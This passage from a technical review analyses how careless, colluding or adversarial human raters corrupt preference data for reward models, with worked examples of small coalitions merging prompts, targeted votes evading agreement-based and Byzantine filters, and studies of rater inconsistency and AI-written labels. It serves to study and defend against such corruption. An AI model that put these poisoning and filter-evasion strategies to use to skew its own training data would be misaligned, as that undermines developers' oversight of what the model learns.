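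Those raters were voting for the treatment the expert recommends. On headaches they agree with the expert far more often than the students do, but they still destroy the distinction the adapter depends on. Scoring raters by how often they agree with the expert would rank them above the honest students.

A coalition only has to come close to the exact share. At 7% instead of 7.5%, the pooled preference on B is 88.6%, half a percentage point above A. Distinguishing the two prompts by two standard errors then takes about 32,000 proxy labels on each, compared with about 120 without a coalition. The coalition still needs to know roughly how large it is and how sure the honest raters are. If it grows to 10% and keeps voting the same way, it overshoots, and the proxy policy separates the prompts again.

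Carelessness can merge prompts in the same way when it varies from one prompt to another. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models raters with limited attention. A comparison can be hard for them because the two responses are about equally good, or because a large difference is easy to miss, as when a fluent answer is subtly misleading. Votes are close to 50–50 in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model fits a small reward gap to both.

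Suppose the detail that makes the blood test so clearly right on B is buried in a long message, and 16% of raters miss it and guess. The pooled preference on B falls to 88%, so it no longer distinguishes B from A, even though no rater intended this. Xing proves that, without further assumptions, the preference probabilities alone are not enough to separate the rewards from the raters' attention and default tendencies, such as favoring a familiar format.

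### Breaking a condition and reversing a majority

People usually worry that bad raters will outvote the honest ones. A coalition that always votes for painkillers reverses the majority on a prompt once its share of the raters exceeds 1 − 1/(2σ(g)). This threshold is about 43% at g = 2 and 48% at g = 3, but only 9% at g = 0.2, where the honest raters are nearly evenly divided.

The share of raters needed to merge two prompts depends on how close the prompts are. For the prompts with gaps of 2 and 3, it is less than a sixth of the share needed to reverse the majority on B. For gaps of 4 and 5, merging takes only 1.1% of the raters, while reversing either majority takes almost half. The prompts on which honest raters are most confident are therefore among the easiest to merge, even though their majorities are the hardest to reverse.

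The next table shows the coalition on prompt B as it grows. The last column gives the smallest L that works for A and B.

| Coalition's share of raters | Pooled preference for the blood test on B | L needed for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.3% | 1.0 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 4.1 |
| 7% | 88.6% | 21 |
| 7.54% | 88.1% | no finite value |
| 10% | 85.7% | 5.1 |
| 20% | 76.2% | 1.3 |
| 60% | 38.1% | 0.56 |

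At 60%, the majority on B is wrong, yet the proxy policy separates A from B more sharply than the expert does. A modest number of expert labels on B would teach the adapter to replace 38.1% with 95.3%. This works only if no other group of prompts has a pooled preference of 38.1%, because B would otherwise merge with that group.

The two-stage learner can therefore recover more easily from a takeover of prompt B than from the small coalition that leaves the majority intact. For a learner that only trains on the pooled labels, the takeover is worse because it makes the learner favour the wrong treatment. With the small coalition, that learner loses 7 percentage points on B. A defence that only protects majorities therefore suits it better than the two-stage learner.

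### Three or more responses

With two responses, any pooled preference strictly between 0% and 100% corresponds to some reward gap. With three, a single set of rewards has to fit the pooled preferences for all three pairs, and generally no such set exists when the labels come from a mixture of raters.

Suppose the expert gives rest a reward of 0, painkillers 1 and the blood test 2, and 20% of raters again toss coins. The pooled raters prefer painkillers to rest 68.5% of the time, and the blood test to painkillers equally often. Each of these preferences corresponds to a reward gap of 0.776, so the gap between the blood test and rest should be 1.552. But the pooled raters prefer the blood test to rest 80.5% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of only 1.415, so no three rewards can produce all three preferences.

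Xing's general test is that a Bradley–Terry reward fits the preferences exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. In the example they sum to 0.776 + 0.776 − 1.415 = 0.137, so no exact fit exists. Training still returns a reward in such cases. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that this reward minimises the average KL divergence between the observed and predicted preferences, with more weight on pairs that raters compared more often.

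If raters compare the three pairs equally often, the fitted gaps are 0.736, 0.736 and 1.472, and every predicted preference is within one percentage point of the observed one. The misfit caused by coin-tossers is small, but it makes the proxy policy depend on which pairs the data collectors chose. If they had never paired the blood test with rest, the fitted gap between the two would have been 1.552 instead of 1.472. Two prompts with the same expert rewards can therefore get different proxy policies, which violates the original condition of shared level sets but not the relaxed one.

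Raters who target particular pairs can do much more harm. Suppose a coalition of 25% of raters always votes against the blood test and always prefers painkillers to rest. The blood test still beats painkillers with 55% of the labels and rest with 66%, and painkillers beat rest with 80%, so every majority agrees with the expert. But when all pairs are equally common, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their total share of wins. Painkillers have 0.45 + 0.80 = 1.25 and the blood test has 0.55 + 0.66 = 1.21, so the fitted reward puts painkillers first. The coalition would have needed 32% of raters to outvote the honest ones on the blood test against painkillers.

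Xing constructs a similar reversal from uneven attention alone. In one version, raters tend to miss what makes the best of three responses better, so they prefer it to each of the others only 60% of the time. They prefer the second-best to the third 88% of the time, and the fit ranks the second-best response above the best.

A failed loop test shows that one reward function can't explain the labels, but it is poor evidence of sabotage. Xing found loops that exceeded sampling noise in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. Visitors also have different tastes, and *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that a single Bradley–Terry fit treats these differences as noise around an agreed ranking. Modelling each person separately requires repeated comparisons by the same people,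 but in a January 2024 dataset the paper describes, about 90,000 users had cast 240,000 votes, an average of fewer than three each. The loop test also misses the coalition on prompt B, because two responses can't form a loop.

### Repairing merged prompts

When bad raters affect every prompt in the same known way, the learner can correct the pooled preferences by arithmetic. To tell merged prompts apart, the learner needs new information, because their pooled labels are identical.

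Sometimes the model still holds that information. Zhu and colleagues' adapter takes only the encoder's final D + 1 weights as input. *Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (2026) proves that no adapter, however flexible, can recover a distinction that a frozen representation has discarded, but adds that representations can transfer if they keep more than their original task required. A language model's earlier layers may well distinguish A from B even after training on labels that do not. An adapter that used those layers could separate the prompts, but it would have many more than D + 1 inputs and so would lose part of the promised saving in expert labels.

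Unfreezing stage one is the more general repair. *How Fine-Tuning Allows for Effective Meta-Learning* (2021) shows that in certain cases, adjusting the representation takes fewer labels for a new task than keeping it frozen. For merged prompts, the learner must then use the expert labels both to train the encoder to recognise B from the patients' own words and to learn what the expert recommends. At worst, it is back to learning the whole policy from expert labels. With few labels, it may also fit noise and disrupt groups that stage one had right.

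If someone knows which prompts have merged, the expert can label those. About 120 expert labels on each of A and B would be enough to detect, at two standard errors, that the expert treats them differently. The learner must then use these labels to change the encoder or to train a separate rule for B. Adding them to a much larger pool of proxy labels would have almost no effect. Replacing the proxy labels on B and repeating stage one would work, but it requires a second training run.

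Most of the expert's labelling goes into finding the merged prompts. If prompts like B make up 1% of the total, an expert who labels prompts at random needs about 12,000 labels to cover B 120 times. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) analyses a learner that can recognise the prompts with biased feedback. If they make up a share α of all prompts, the learner looks through about 1/α prompts to find each one, but it asks for labels only on those it finds. For B, that reduces the expert's work from about 12,000 labels to 120. The learner cannot recognise these prompts from the pooled labels, which are the same on A and B, so it needs other information, such as a record of which rater supplied each label.

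## How often are raters careless or adversarial, and what damage follows?

In the examples above, coalitions of 1.1%, 7.5% and 11% of raters were each enough to merge two groups of prompts. Nobody has published a count of such raters in real teams. The available evidence is of three kinds. Studies of disagreement in preference data put a rough upper limit on carelessness. Reports from paid rating work show that cheating happens, but not how often. Experiments in which researchers corrupt labels on purpose measure the damage from a given share of bad labels.

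### Disagreement between raters

People who compare the same two responses often disagree. In *TaP* (2025), which describes a method of generating preference data, human raters chose one of two responses or declared a tie, and they agreed nearly 80% of the time on 300 samples. Agreement was lower in *SocialArena* (2026), a test of language models' social intelligence in which three people gave each item one of four labels. All three agreed on 39% of the items and all three differed on 8%, whereas random guessing would have produced 6% and 38%. Two of the three raters, picked at random, would have agreed 57% of the time.

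If careless raters guess independently, they make up less than about 16% of raters in *TaP* and 35% in *SocialArena*. Those shares would account for all the disagreement if honest raters always agreed, but honest raters disagree too. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two honest raters facing a reward gap of 1 agree only 61% of the time. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five judges all agreed on roughly a quarter of the items. Five honest raters would be unanimous about as often (24%) if each picked the better response three times out of four.

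### Raters who contradict themselves

Comparing raters with themselves gets closer to measuring carelessness. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* with two datasets: PRISM, in which people score AI responses by how much they like them, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people score prompts from 0 to 100 by how harmful it would be to answer them. They used a language model to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores.

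| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs compared | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (20%) | 240 (36%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56% | 37% |
| Average difference between the two scores | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

The PRISM figures partly reflect differences in the AI's responses, because pairs were matched by prompt. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses, so in the other 71 the rater may have had a good reason to change the score. The overall rate is also uncertain, since a robustness check in the same paper found 55% of 43,933 PRISM pairs inconsistent at the same similarity cut-off, not 20%.

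Ghafouri and colleagues applied a second measure to PluriHarms to see whether inconsistency affects the labels used for training. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and divided the variance of each rater's scores within a theme by the variance of random sets of the same rater's scores. A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. They then split the raters at the median ratio and simulated panels of five raters, taking a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50 for harm. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by more than 13 points.

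Both numbers probably overstate the effect of the filter. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.19 points higher than the other half, so removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. The paper's appendix reports that 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half voted and 11 when only the less consistent half did. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two counts. If so, the filter alone would flip about 11%. Some of those flips may come from close votes that any change of panel would tip, and the simulation has no randomly chosen half as a control.

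The direction of the shift is harder to dismiss, because inconsistency and average harm score had a correlation of −0.65 across raters. Dropping inconsistent raters therefore makes the labels stricter, but not necessarily closer to an expert's. A rater who distinguishes sharply between mild and severe prompts on one theme also gets a high inconsistency ratio, so a filter would remove that rater along with careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model.

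### Carelessness, unformed opinions and real ambiguity

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the same person had scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt at different times, and the scores were 15 to 90 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by hand and classified 25 as non-attitudes, meaning the rater had no opinion to report. For example, one person scored the reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers attributed another 14 cases to preferences that raters construct on the spot. In one of these, someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could find either balanced or evasive. One case looked like a real opinion that had not yet settled.

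Only four of the 44 cases looked like plain inattention or confusion about the task. In one, the AI had merely repeated the user's words, and the rater scored this 47 one time and 1 another. This count probably underestimates inattention, since someone who isn't reading might also give a greeting 10 one day and 100 the next.

Other findings suggest that carelessness is not the main cause of raters' inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks. The PluriHarms raters vary continuously in reliability rather than dividing into a reliable group and an unreliable one. Age, education, politics and personality measures explain almost none of this variation, so a developer could not use them to screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

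Ratings also varied with wording. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the score pairs differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a rephrased version. These two versions may not be equivalent, because raters scored the first 15 points higher on average, and only one researcher had judged them equivalent.

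In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found evidence that people often hold their opinions weakly. The study asked 50 people to choose between AI responses and explain their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected and described it as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and many defended the response they had rejected. The experiment shows that a rater's written explanation is poor evidence of a firm preference. It doesn't show that 91% of labels are wrong, because nobody swaps the responses in ordinary rating work.

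Attentive people also disagree when a text has several valid readings. In *CEI* (2026), a benchmark about sarcasm, deflection and other indirect speech, three raters judged each scenario, and all three agreed on only 14% of the scenarios. Their agreement score was 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

An unformed opinion gives the learner no more information than a coin toss, and a rater who has many of them counts as careless here. But when a text is ambiguous and the expert is also torn between two responses, an even split among the proxy raters is correct. A more careful rater would fix a label caused by inattention, but the replacement for a rater torn over an ambiguous text would probably be torn too.

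### Spam, borrowed accounts and AI-written answers

Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, ran a programme for Google called Bulba Experts. According to internal documents obtained by the magazine *Inc.* and described by the technology news site Futurism, contributors flooded the programme with spam between March 2023 and April 2024, including gibberish, false information and text generated by GPT models. Scale AI replied that it had safeguards "to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers", as quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025). Most of the spam described is written work, so the documents provide little evidence of how many preference labels were bad.

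Screening also makes mistakes. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes company files that labelled some workers as cheating and listed others as mistakenly banned. Developers also can't be sure who is using an account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI-training platforms such as Scale AI's Outlier. The buyer of an account inherits the seller's record of good work.

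Some raters use AI to do their work. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) interviewed contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. One said that in a group of thousands, "tons" had been caught using AI. Mercor, the company that hired two of the contractors, says it prohibits the practice and removes anyone confirmed to have done it. Neither the contractor nor Mercor gave a rate. Equity Mates' *The people paid to train AI are outsourcing their work to AI* describes an early Swiss study that hired 44 crowd workers and estimated that AI had done 33% to 46% of their work, but the sample was small.

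Survey researchers have the same problem and have studied it more. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an automated respondent that passed 99.8% of quality checks, including logic puzzles, over 6,000 trials. Attention checks therefore no longer prove that a human is answering, though this result doesn't show how many respondents are automated. A study linked to the survey platform Prolific concluded that chatbots are not yet infiltrating survey data. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that two of its authors work for Prolific and that the participants already had high approval ratings. The finding therefore applies, at best, to well-vetted participants. Westwood also objects that outsiders can't verify it because Prolific hasn't let them use its detection tool.

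A rater who submits AI-generated labels can look unusually reliable, because the labels are not random. In *TaP*, AI raters agreed with one another more than 90% of the time and with humans close to 80% of the time or more. But raters who use the same model share its mistakes, so in effect they collude without meaning to. If a third of raters secretly used the same model, they would form a majority in 26% of three-person panels. The choice of model also matters, because *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that any two AI raters gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of samples.

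There is no publicly confirmed case of a paid rater deliberately sabotaging a model. The closest is a contractor who anonymously told Cox of trying to sabotage training by choosing responses at random or picking the worst one. The contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, doubted that this made much difference because hundreds of other people were also rating. If one rater in 300 reversed every label, a pooled preference would indeed fall only slightly, from 88.1% to 87.8%. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that sabotage is rare, because a saboteur whose labels resemble honest mistakes would seldom be caught.

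### What corrupted labels do to a reward model

Wu also measured the effect of bad labels by training reward models on HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons, with a random share of the preferences reversed. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses for a model with 86 million parameters, while a model with 2 billion parameters required 33%. The formula for reversed raters in the previous section gives similar figures. Under that formula, reversing 20% of labels halves a reward gap of 2, and reversing about 25% halves a very small one.

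This damage barely showed up in accuracy, the usual measure of quality, which is the share of comparisons on which the model scores the preferred response higher. With 10% of labels reversed, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, and with 30% reversed, the small model still scored above 61%. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and random reversals shrink the gap between the two rewards long before they change which is higher. Accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. With 10% of labels reversed, the model's preference flipped on 11% of pairs.

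The damage depends on which labels are corrupted as well as how many. With 30% of labels reversed, the small model flipped its preference on 23% of pairs under one selection of labels and 40% under another. Reversing half of all labels at random, which leaves no information in them, flipped its preference on 44%.

Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and scored the chosen responses with a reference model trained on the original labels. The gain from this selection shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%. Every corrupted model still gave its own choices higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement. The model trained on pure noise tended to give longer responses higher scores. Because the reference model was trained on the same human labels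 before they were corrupted, the experiment compares the results with the uncorrupted result, not with an expert's judgement.

One reversed rater distorts the pooled labels as much as two who answer at random, so about 33% or 65% of raters would have to answer at random to halve the reward gap in these models. These shares are high compared with the upper limits of 16% and 35% calculated earlier from disagreement. However, those limits come from other datasets, and Wu added corruption to whatever carelessness HH-RLHF already contained.

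The two-stage learner is more sensitive. Reversing 16% of labels raises the Lipschitz constant L from 1 to about 3 for prompts with gaps near 2. When D = 10, this makes the number of expert labels sufficient under the bound of Zhu and colleagues about 60,000 times larger, even though an accuracy test would show little wrong.

Preference data can contain large errors that go unnoticed even when no rater is careless or adversarial. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, that people found only by inspecting the data by hand, months after release. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples.

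### Steering a model with truthful labels

Whoever assigns the work can influence a model even if every rater is careful and honest. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) studied a collector who decides which people judge which items. The collector knows how people judged earlier items but not how they will judge new ones. Each person's workload stays the same, and every item receives the same number of judgements. The experiments simulated this by selecting from judgements people had already made, without altering them.

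In DICES, a dataset of judgements about whether chatbot responses are unsafe, the assignments also preserved the demographic mix of each item's raters. Compared with assignments that ignored past judgements, steering towards "unsafe" increased the share of new responses that the trained model flagged by 63 percentage points in one design, and by 5, 9 and 6 points in the other three. The 6-point estimate was statistically compatible with no effect, and it became −5.5 with a different set of comparison assignments.

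The other dataset, Road, contains 48 people's ratings of hazards in traffic videos. Steering on this dataset raised the model's scores by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale or lowered them by 3.5, depending on the intended direction. The share of videos flagged as highly hazardous rose by 12 percentage points or fell by 9.

This works because past judgements help predict how people will disagree. Liu and colleagues studied models meant to represent a community, but the same method could violate the condition of shared level sets when the target is an expert's policy. Suppose half the student doctors order blood tests for 10% of headaches and 20% of sprained wrists, while the other, more cautious half order them for 20% and 30%. Every student distinguishes the two complaints. But if the cautious students judge only headaches and the others judge only wrists, the pooled preference is 20% for both,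 and the proxy policy no longer distinguishes them.

A filter for false labels would not detect this steering, since each person gave the same answer they would have given under any other assignment. Checks on how much each person contributed would not detect it either, because those totals are unchanged. An auditor would need the record of who judged what and how the collector made those assignments. Liu and colleagues also tested a safeguard that fixed half of the assignments by a rule that ignored people's judgements. On Road, this narrowed the gap between the models steered up and those steered down from 7.0 points to 2.8 for one type of model, and from 9.0 to 3.5 for another, without reducing the number of labels.

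## Can the ratings alone reveal which raters to trust?

A learner that knows who supplied each label can compare raters with one another, even if no expert has checked their work. Good raters agree with each other more often than chance because they all tend to choose the right answer. Someone choosing by coin toss agrees with each other rater half the time. Most methods for judging raters without expert labels use this pattern, and they all need some assumption from outside the data about which raters tend to be right.

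### Accuracy from agreement

The idea comes from medicine, where Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, asked how often each observer makes mistakes in a patient's record when nobody knows the true answers. Their method first guesses the right answers, for example by majority vote, and estimates each observer's error rates against that guess. It then makes a new guess that gives more weight to the more accurate observers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Dawid and Skene call this a "slow but sure" way to find the error rates that best explain the answers.

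When each comparison has two possible answers, simple arithmetic shows why the ratings alone can reveal which raters to trust. Suppose each rater is right with a fixed probability on every comparison, and let a = 2 × accuracy − 1. Then a is 1 for a rater who is always right, 0 for one who guesses by coin toss, and −1 for one who is always wrong. Take three raters who are right 90%, 80% and 30% of the time, which gives a = 0.8, 0.6 and −0.4. The learner is not given these numbers and can measure only how often the raters agree.

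| Pair | Comparisons on which they agree | Share of agreements minus share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Raters 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| Raters 1 and 3 | 34% | −0.32 |
| Raters 2 and 3 | 38% | −0.24 |

If the raters err independently, each number in the last column is the product of two values of a. Multiplying the two numbers that involve rater 1 and dividing by the third cancels the other raters:

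a₁² = (0.48 × −0.32) / (−0.24) = 0.64.

So a₁ is either 0.8 or −0.8, which means rater 1 is right either 90% or 10% of the time. The sign of a₁ also determines the other two raters' accuracies, so the three accuracies are either 90%, 80% and 30% or 10%, 20% and 70%. Both sets predict the same rates of agreement between raters, so no number of further comparisons can show which is correct.

Choosing between the two solutions requires an extra assumption. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists three common ones: every rater is right at least half the time, the raters are right at least half the time on average, or one particular rater is. The first rules out both solutions here. The second picks the true one, since the raters' average accuracy is 67% in that solution and 33% in the other. The third works if somebody can vouch for rater 1.

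Given the raters' accuracies, the learner can combine their votes better than a simple majority does. The best rule weights each vote by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rater's accuracy. The three raters' weights are 2.20, 1.39 and −0.85, and the negative weight makes rater 3's vote count for the opposite answer. A simple majority is right 79.8% of the time, and the weighted vote is right 90.2% of the time. If the learner used the wrong solution for the accuracies, the weighted vote would be right only 9.8% of the time.

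Real estimates are noisy. If raters 2 and 3 have 100 comparisons in common, the figure of −0.24 has a standard error of about 0.1, and dividing by it can make the answer very inaccurate. Bonald and Combes (2016) avoid this in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*. According to *Spectral Clustering for Crowdsourcing with Inherently Distinct Task Types* (2023), their method compares each rater with the two colleagues whose agreement with each other is furthest from chance. It first finds the size of *a*, then works out the sign separately. Bonald and Combes prove that the method's worst-case error matches the best that any method can achieve. That error depends on the three most informative raters and on the average reliability of the whole group.

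### Raters who err together

All of this relies on raters making their mistakes independently, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies as the key assumption of Dawid and Skene's model. Colluding raters violate this assumption. If three raters always report the result of one shared coin toss, their labels contain no information about the correct answer. But every pair agrees 100% of the time, so the formula gives a² = 1 × 1/1 = 1, and the method scores all three as infallible.

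Adding honest raters doesn't necessarily correct this. If seven independent raters who are each right 80% of the time join three colluders, the model can explain the ratings in two ways. It can treat the right answers as the truth and the colluders as guessing at random, or treat the colluders' shared coin as the truth and the honest raters as guessing. With plenty of data, the average log-likelihood per comparison is −6.2 for the first explanation and −5.5 for the second, so the second fits better. Two colluders out of ten would not be enough for this. An estimate that starts from the majority vote may still settle on the first explanation, because it fits better than any explanation close to it, but a more thorough search would find the second, which is wrong. Raters who secretly copy their answers from the same language model would create a similar problem.

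Errors also coincide when some comparisons are harder than others. Suppose all raters are honest, and half the comparisons have a reward gap of 4 while half have a gap near zero. Each rater chooses the better response 98% of the time on the easy comparisons and 50% on the hard ones, so their average accuracy is 74%. But the raters agree so much on the easy half that the formula estimates their accuracy at 84%. *Spectral Clustering for Crowdsourcing with Inherently Distinct Task Types* addresses this by extending the model to two types of task, easy and hard.

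Shared misconceptions are the most serious case for learning an expert's policy. In these models, the "truth" is whatever hidden answer best explains the raters' agreement. In the clinic example, student doctors order a blood test for 10% of morning headaches, and the expert orders one for 90%. If all the raters are students, the inferred answer for morning headaches is painkillers, and a student who recommends the blood test gets a low score. Agreement can show which raters follow the group's consensus, but the expert may not share that consensus.

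### Raters who can do anything

Later work drops the assumption that every rater follows a simple statistical pattern. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) lets almost half the raters behave in any way, including choosing their errors task by task and colluding perfectly. The remaining raters must err independently, each with a fixed error rate. Under those conditions, the paper's algorithm gives estimates of the error rates that approach the true values as the data grow.

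Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, point out that this guarantee needs most raters to label most tasks. Their method works when each rater overlaps with only some of the others. It starts from a square table of the agreement scores from the example above, with one row and one column for each rater. If all the raters are honest, each entry is a product aᵢaⱼ, so every row is a multiple of every other row. An adversarial rater can corrupt the entries in his own row and column, but not the entries for pairs of honest raters.

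The algorithm estimates a rater's value of a from each colleague by dividing the pair's agreement score by the current estimate of the colleague's a. Honest colleagues all give about the same result, but adversaries can give anything. The algorithm therefore discards up to F of the highest and F of the lowest results, averages the rest, does the same for every other rater, and repeats. Suppose a rater with a = 0.8 has five honest colleagues and two colluders who answer from the same coin flips. The honest colleagues each give 0.8 and the colluders give 0. With F = 2, the algorithm discards the two zeros and gets an average of 0.8. The method assumes that honest raters do better than chance, which determines the sign of the estimates.

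Ma and Olshevsky work out how much overlap this requires. When overlaps are random and no rater has more than F corrupt colleagues, the main terms of their formula for the number of colleagues needed are log n + 2F·log log n, where n is the number of raters. For 1,000 raters, this comes to about 7 colleagues if everyone is honest and about 26 if up to five of a rater's colleagues may be corrupt. Their method beat twelve others by a wide margin in tests with adversarial raters, although Ma and Olshevsky had to add the adversaries to the real datasets themselves. None of these methods works on a dataset with only one label per comparison, because no two raters judge the same comparison.

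A single score per rater can also miss raters who lie only on chosen prompts. In an earlier example, a coalition of 7.5% of raters merged two groups of prompts by always voting for painkillers on group B, where honest raters choose the blood test 95% of the time. Suppose each rater labels 100 comparisons, five from group B and the rest from group A, where honest raters choose the blood test 88% of the time. An honest rater chooses the blood test about 88 times in total, and a coalition member about 84 times. An honest rater's total typically varies by about 3 by chance, so the totals can't reliably separate the two kinds of rater.

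The five labels on group B are far more revealing, because an honest rater would get all five wrong about three times in ten million. But the learner doesn't know that these five belong together. Honest raters make about 12 errors each, so each of them also has some set of five comparisons that they got wrong. The learner needs either a list of suspicious groups drawn up in advance or evidence that several raters deviate on the same comparisons.

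### Voters who reverse their answers

Ranking items from pairwise votes is closer to preference learning because it uses the Bradley–Terry model. Suh and colleagues studied how to find the best items on a long list from such votes when a share η of the voters is faithful and the rest have the opposite preferences. The pooled labels therefore follow the earlier formula for reversed raters, with ε = 1 − η.

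Reversed voters pull every pooled preference towards 50%, multiplying its distance from 50% by 2η − 1. At η = 0.6, an honest preference of 88% becomes 57.6%, so the distance falls from 38 percentage points to 7.6. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of votes, so measuring a distance one fifth as large with the same relative precision takes 25 times as many votes. This explains the factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², or 1/(2η − 1)², given earlier for a known share.

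When η is unknown, the learner has to estimate it first. A reversed voter is reversed on every comparison, so one person's answers to different comparisons are correlated. The method uses tensor decomposition, which separates mixed populations by how their answers to several questions vary together. The number of votes its guarantee requires is proportional to 1/(2η − 1)⁴. At η = 0.9, that is 2.4 times as many as with fully faithful voters, compared with 1.6 times when η is known. At η = 0.6, it is 625 times as many, compared with 25 times when η is known.

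Not knowing the share η also increases the number of votes needed for close decisions. Halving the score gap between the last item on the winning list and the first one off it multiplies the number of votes needed by 4 when η is known and by 16 in the guarantee for unknown η.

Suh and colleagues assume that η is above one half, meaning that most voters are faithful. When η is below one half, swapping the answers, as described earlier, works only if we already know that most voters are reversed. Otherwise, we can't distinguish 60% faithful voters and one ranking from 40% faithful voters and the opposite ranking, because both produce the same votes. This is the same sign ambiguity as in the three-rater example, and assuming a faithful majority resolves it.

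### Filtering voters before ranking

Real saboteurs have no reason to act as exact mirror images of honest raters. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) allows the bad voters to coordinate and to know the honest votes, the true scores and the algorithm. It calls them Byzantine, the usual computer science term for participants who may fail or cheat in any way.

The starting point is Rank Centrality, an established algorithm that turns votes into a random walk between items. The walk tends to go from less preferred items to more preferred ones. If the votes follow the Bradley–Terry model, the share of time the walk spends on each item is proportional to e^r, where r is the item's reward. With honest voters, the algorithm's error goes to zero as votes accumulate.

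Collecting more votes does not remove the error if a constant share of voters is Byzantine. Suppose honest voters prefer the blood test to painkillers 88.1% of the time, and 10% of all voters always choose painkillers. The pooled preference for the blood test is then 79.3%, and the random walk spends that share of its time on the blood test however many votes there are. Datar and colleagues prove in general that if every Byzantine voter always picks the worse item, there are true scores for which the error stays above a fixed level that grows with the Byzantine share. Byzantine voters can use this strategy without knowing how anyone else voted. In a simulation with 200 items, it made the final ranking essentially random when about 30% of voters were Byzantine. They needed less than half of the votes because they opposed the better item every time, while honest voters sometimes chose the worse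 one.

Byzantine Spectral Ranking removes suspicious voters before it runs the walk. For each item, a group of voters compares that item with the same set of opponents. If an honest voter has an 88% chance of choosing the item over each of 20 opponents, they will choose it about 18 times, give or take 1.5, so a voter who never chooses it stands out.

Colluders could make their totals look normal by voting for the item in its comparisons with half the opponents and against it in the rest. The algorithm therefore tries every way of assigning a plus or minus sign to the opponents. For each assignment, it adds up each voter's votes with those signs, uses a median to find the typical sum, and marks the voters who are far from it. Under the right assignment, the colluders' deviations all add up in one direction. If the algorithm marks more voters than chance should produce, it removes them. A saboteur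 whose votes stay close to the honest pattern remains, but can't change the result by much.

If the Byzantine share of voters is below one half, the ranking error goes to zero as the number of items and votes per pair grow. But the method tries every way of assigning signs to the opponents, and 20 opponents allow 2²⁰, or about a million, assignments. For n items, the running time grows at least as fast as n^(5C²+1), where the constant C sets how densely the items are compared. Even with C = 1, that is n⁶. A faster version splits the opponents into small groups, of ten when n = 1,000, and tries only the assignments within each group. It runs in time proportional to n² and has a similar guarantee.

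The guarantee says little about any real dataset. The bound on the relative error is

480·b^(5/2)·max(log n/k, √(log log n/log n)),

where k is the number of votes per pair and b is the ratio of the largest e^r to the smallest. If the best and worst responses differ in reward by 2, the factor in front is already about 71,000. Even if all the items were equally good, the bound would fall below 1 only when n has about 1.5 million digits, and an error of 1 is no better than ignoring the votes. Datar and colleagues also calculate that the fast version's filter, as the theory sets it, can't remove anyone until there are more than 10²¹ items.

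They therefore loosened the filter's thresholds for their experiments. The strategy that most damaged the filtered ranking was to have all the Byzantine voters follow one random order, and in that case the filter roughly halved the error of Rank Centrality. They also tested the filter on 5,000 people's complete rankings of ten kinds of sushi. It reduced the error in most cases but improved the order of the items only a little, since five of the ten kinds had similar scores. They needed complete rankings because most real datasets either don't identify the voters or don't have one voter compare the same item with many others. Preference data for language models has the same problem, since a rater usually sees only two responses to a prompt.

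### Why half the raters is the limit

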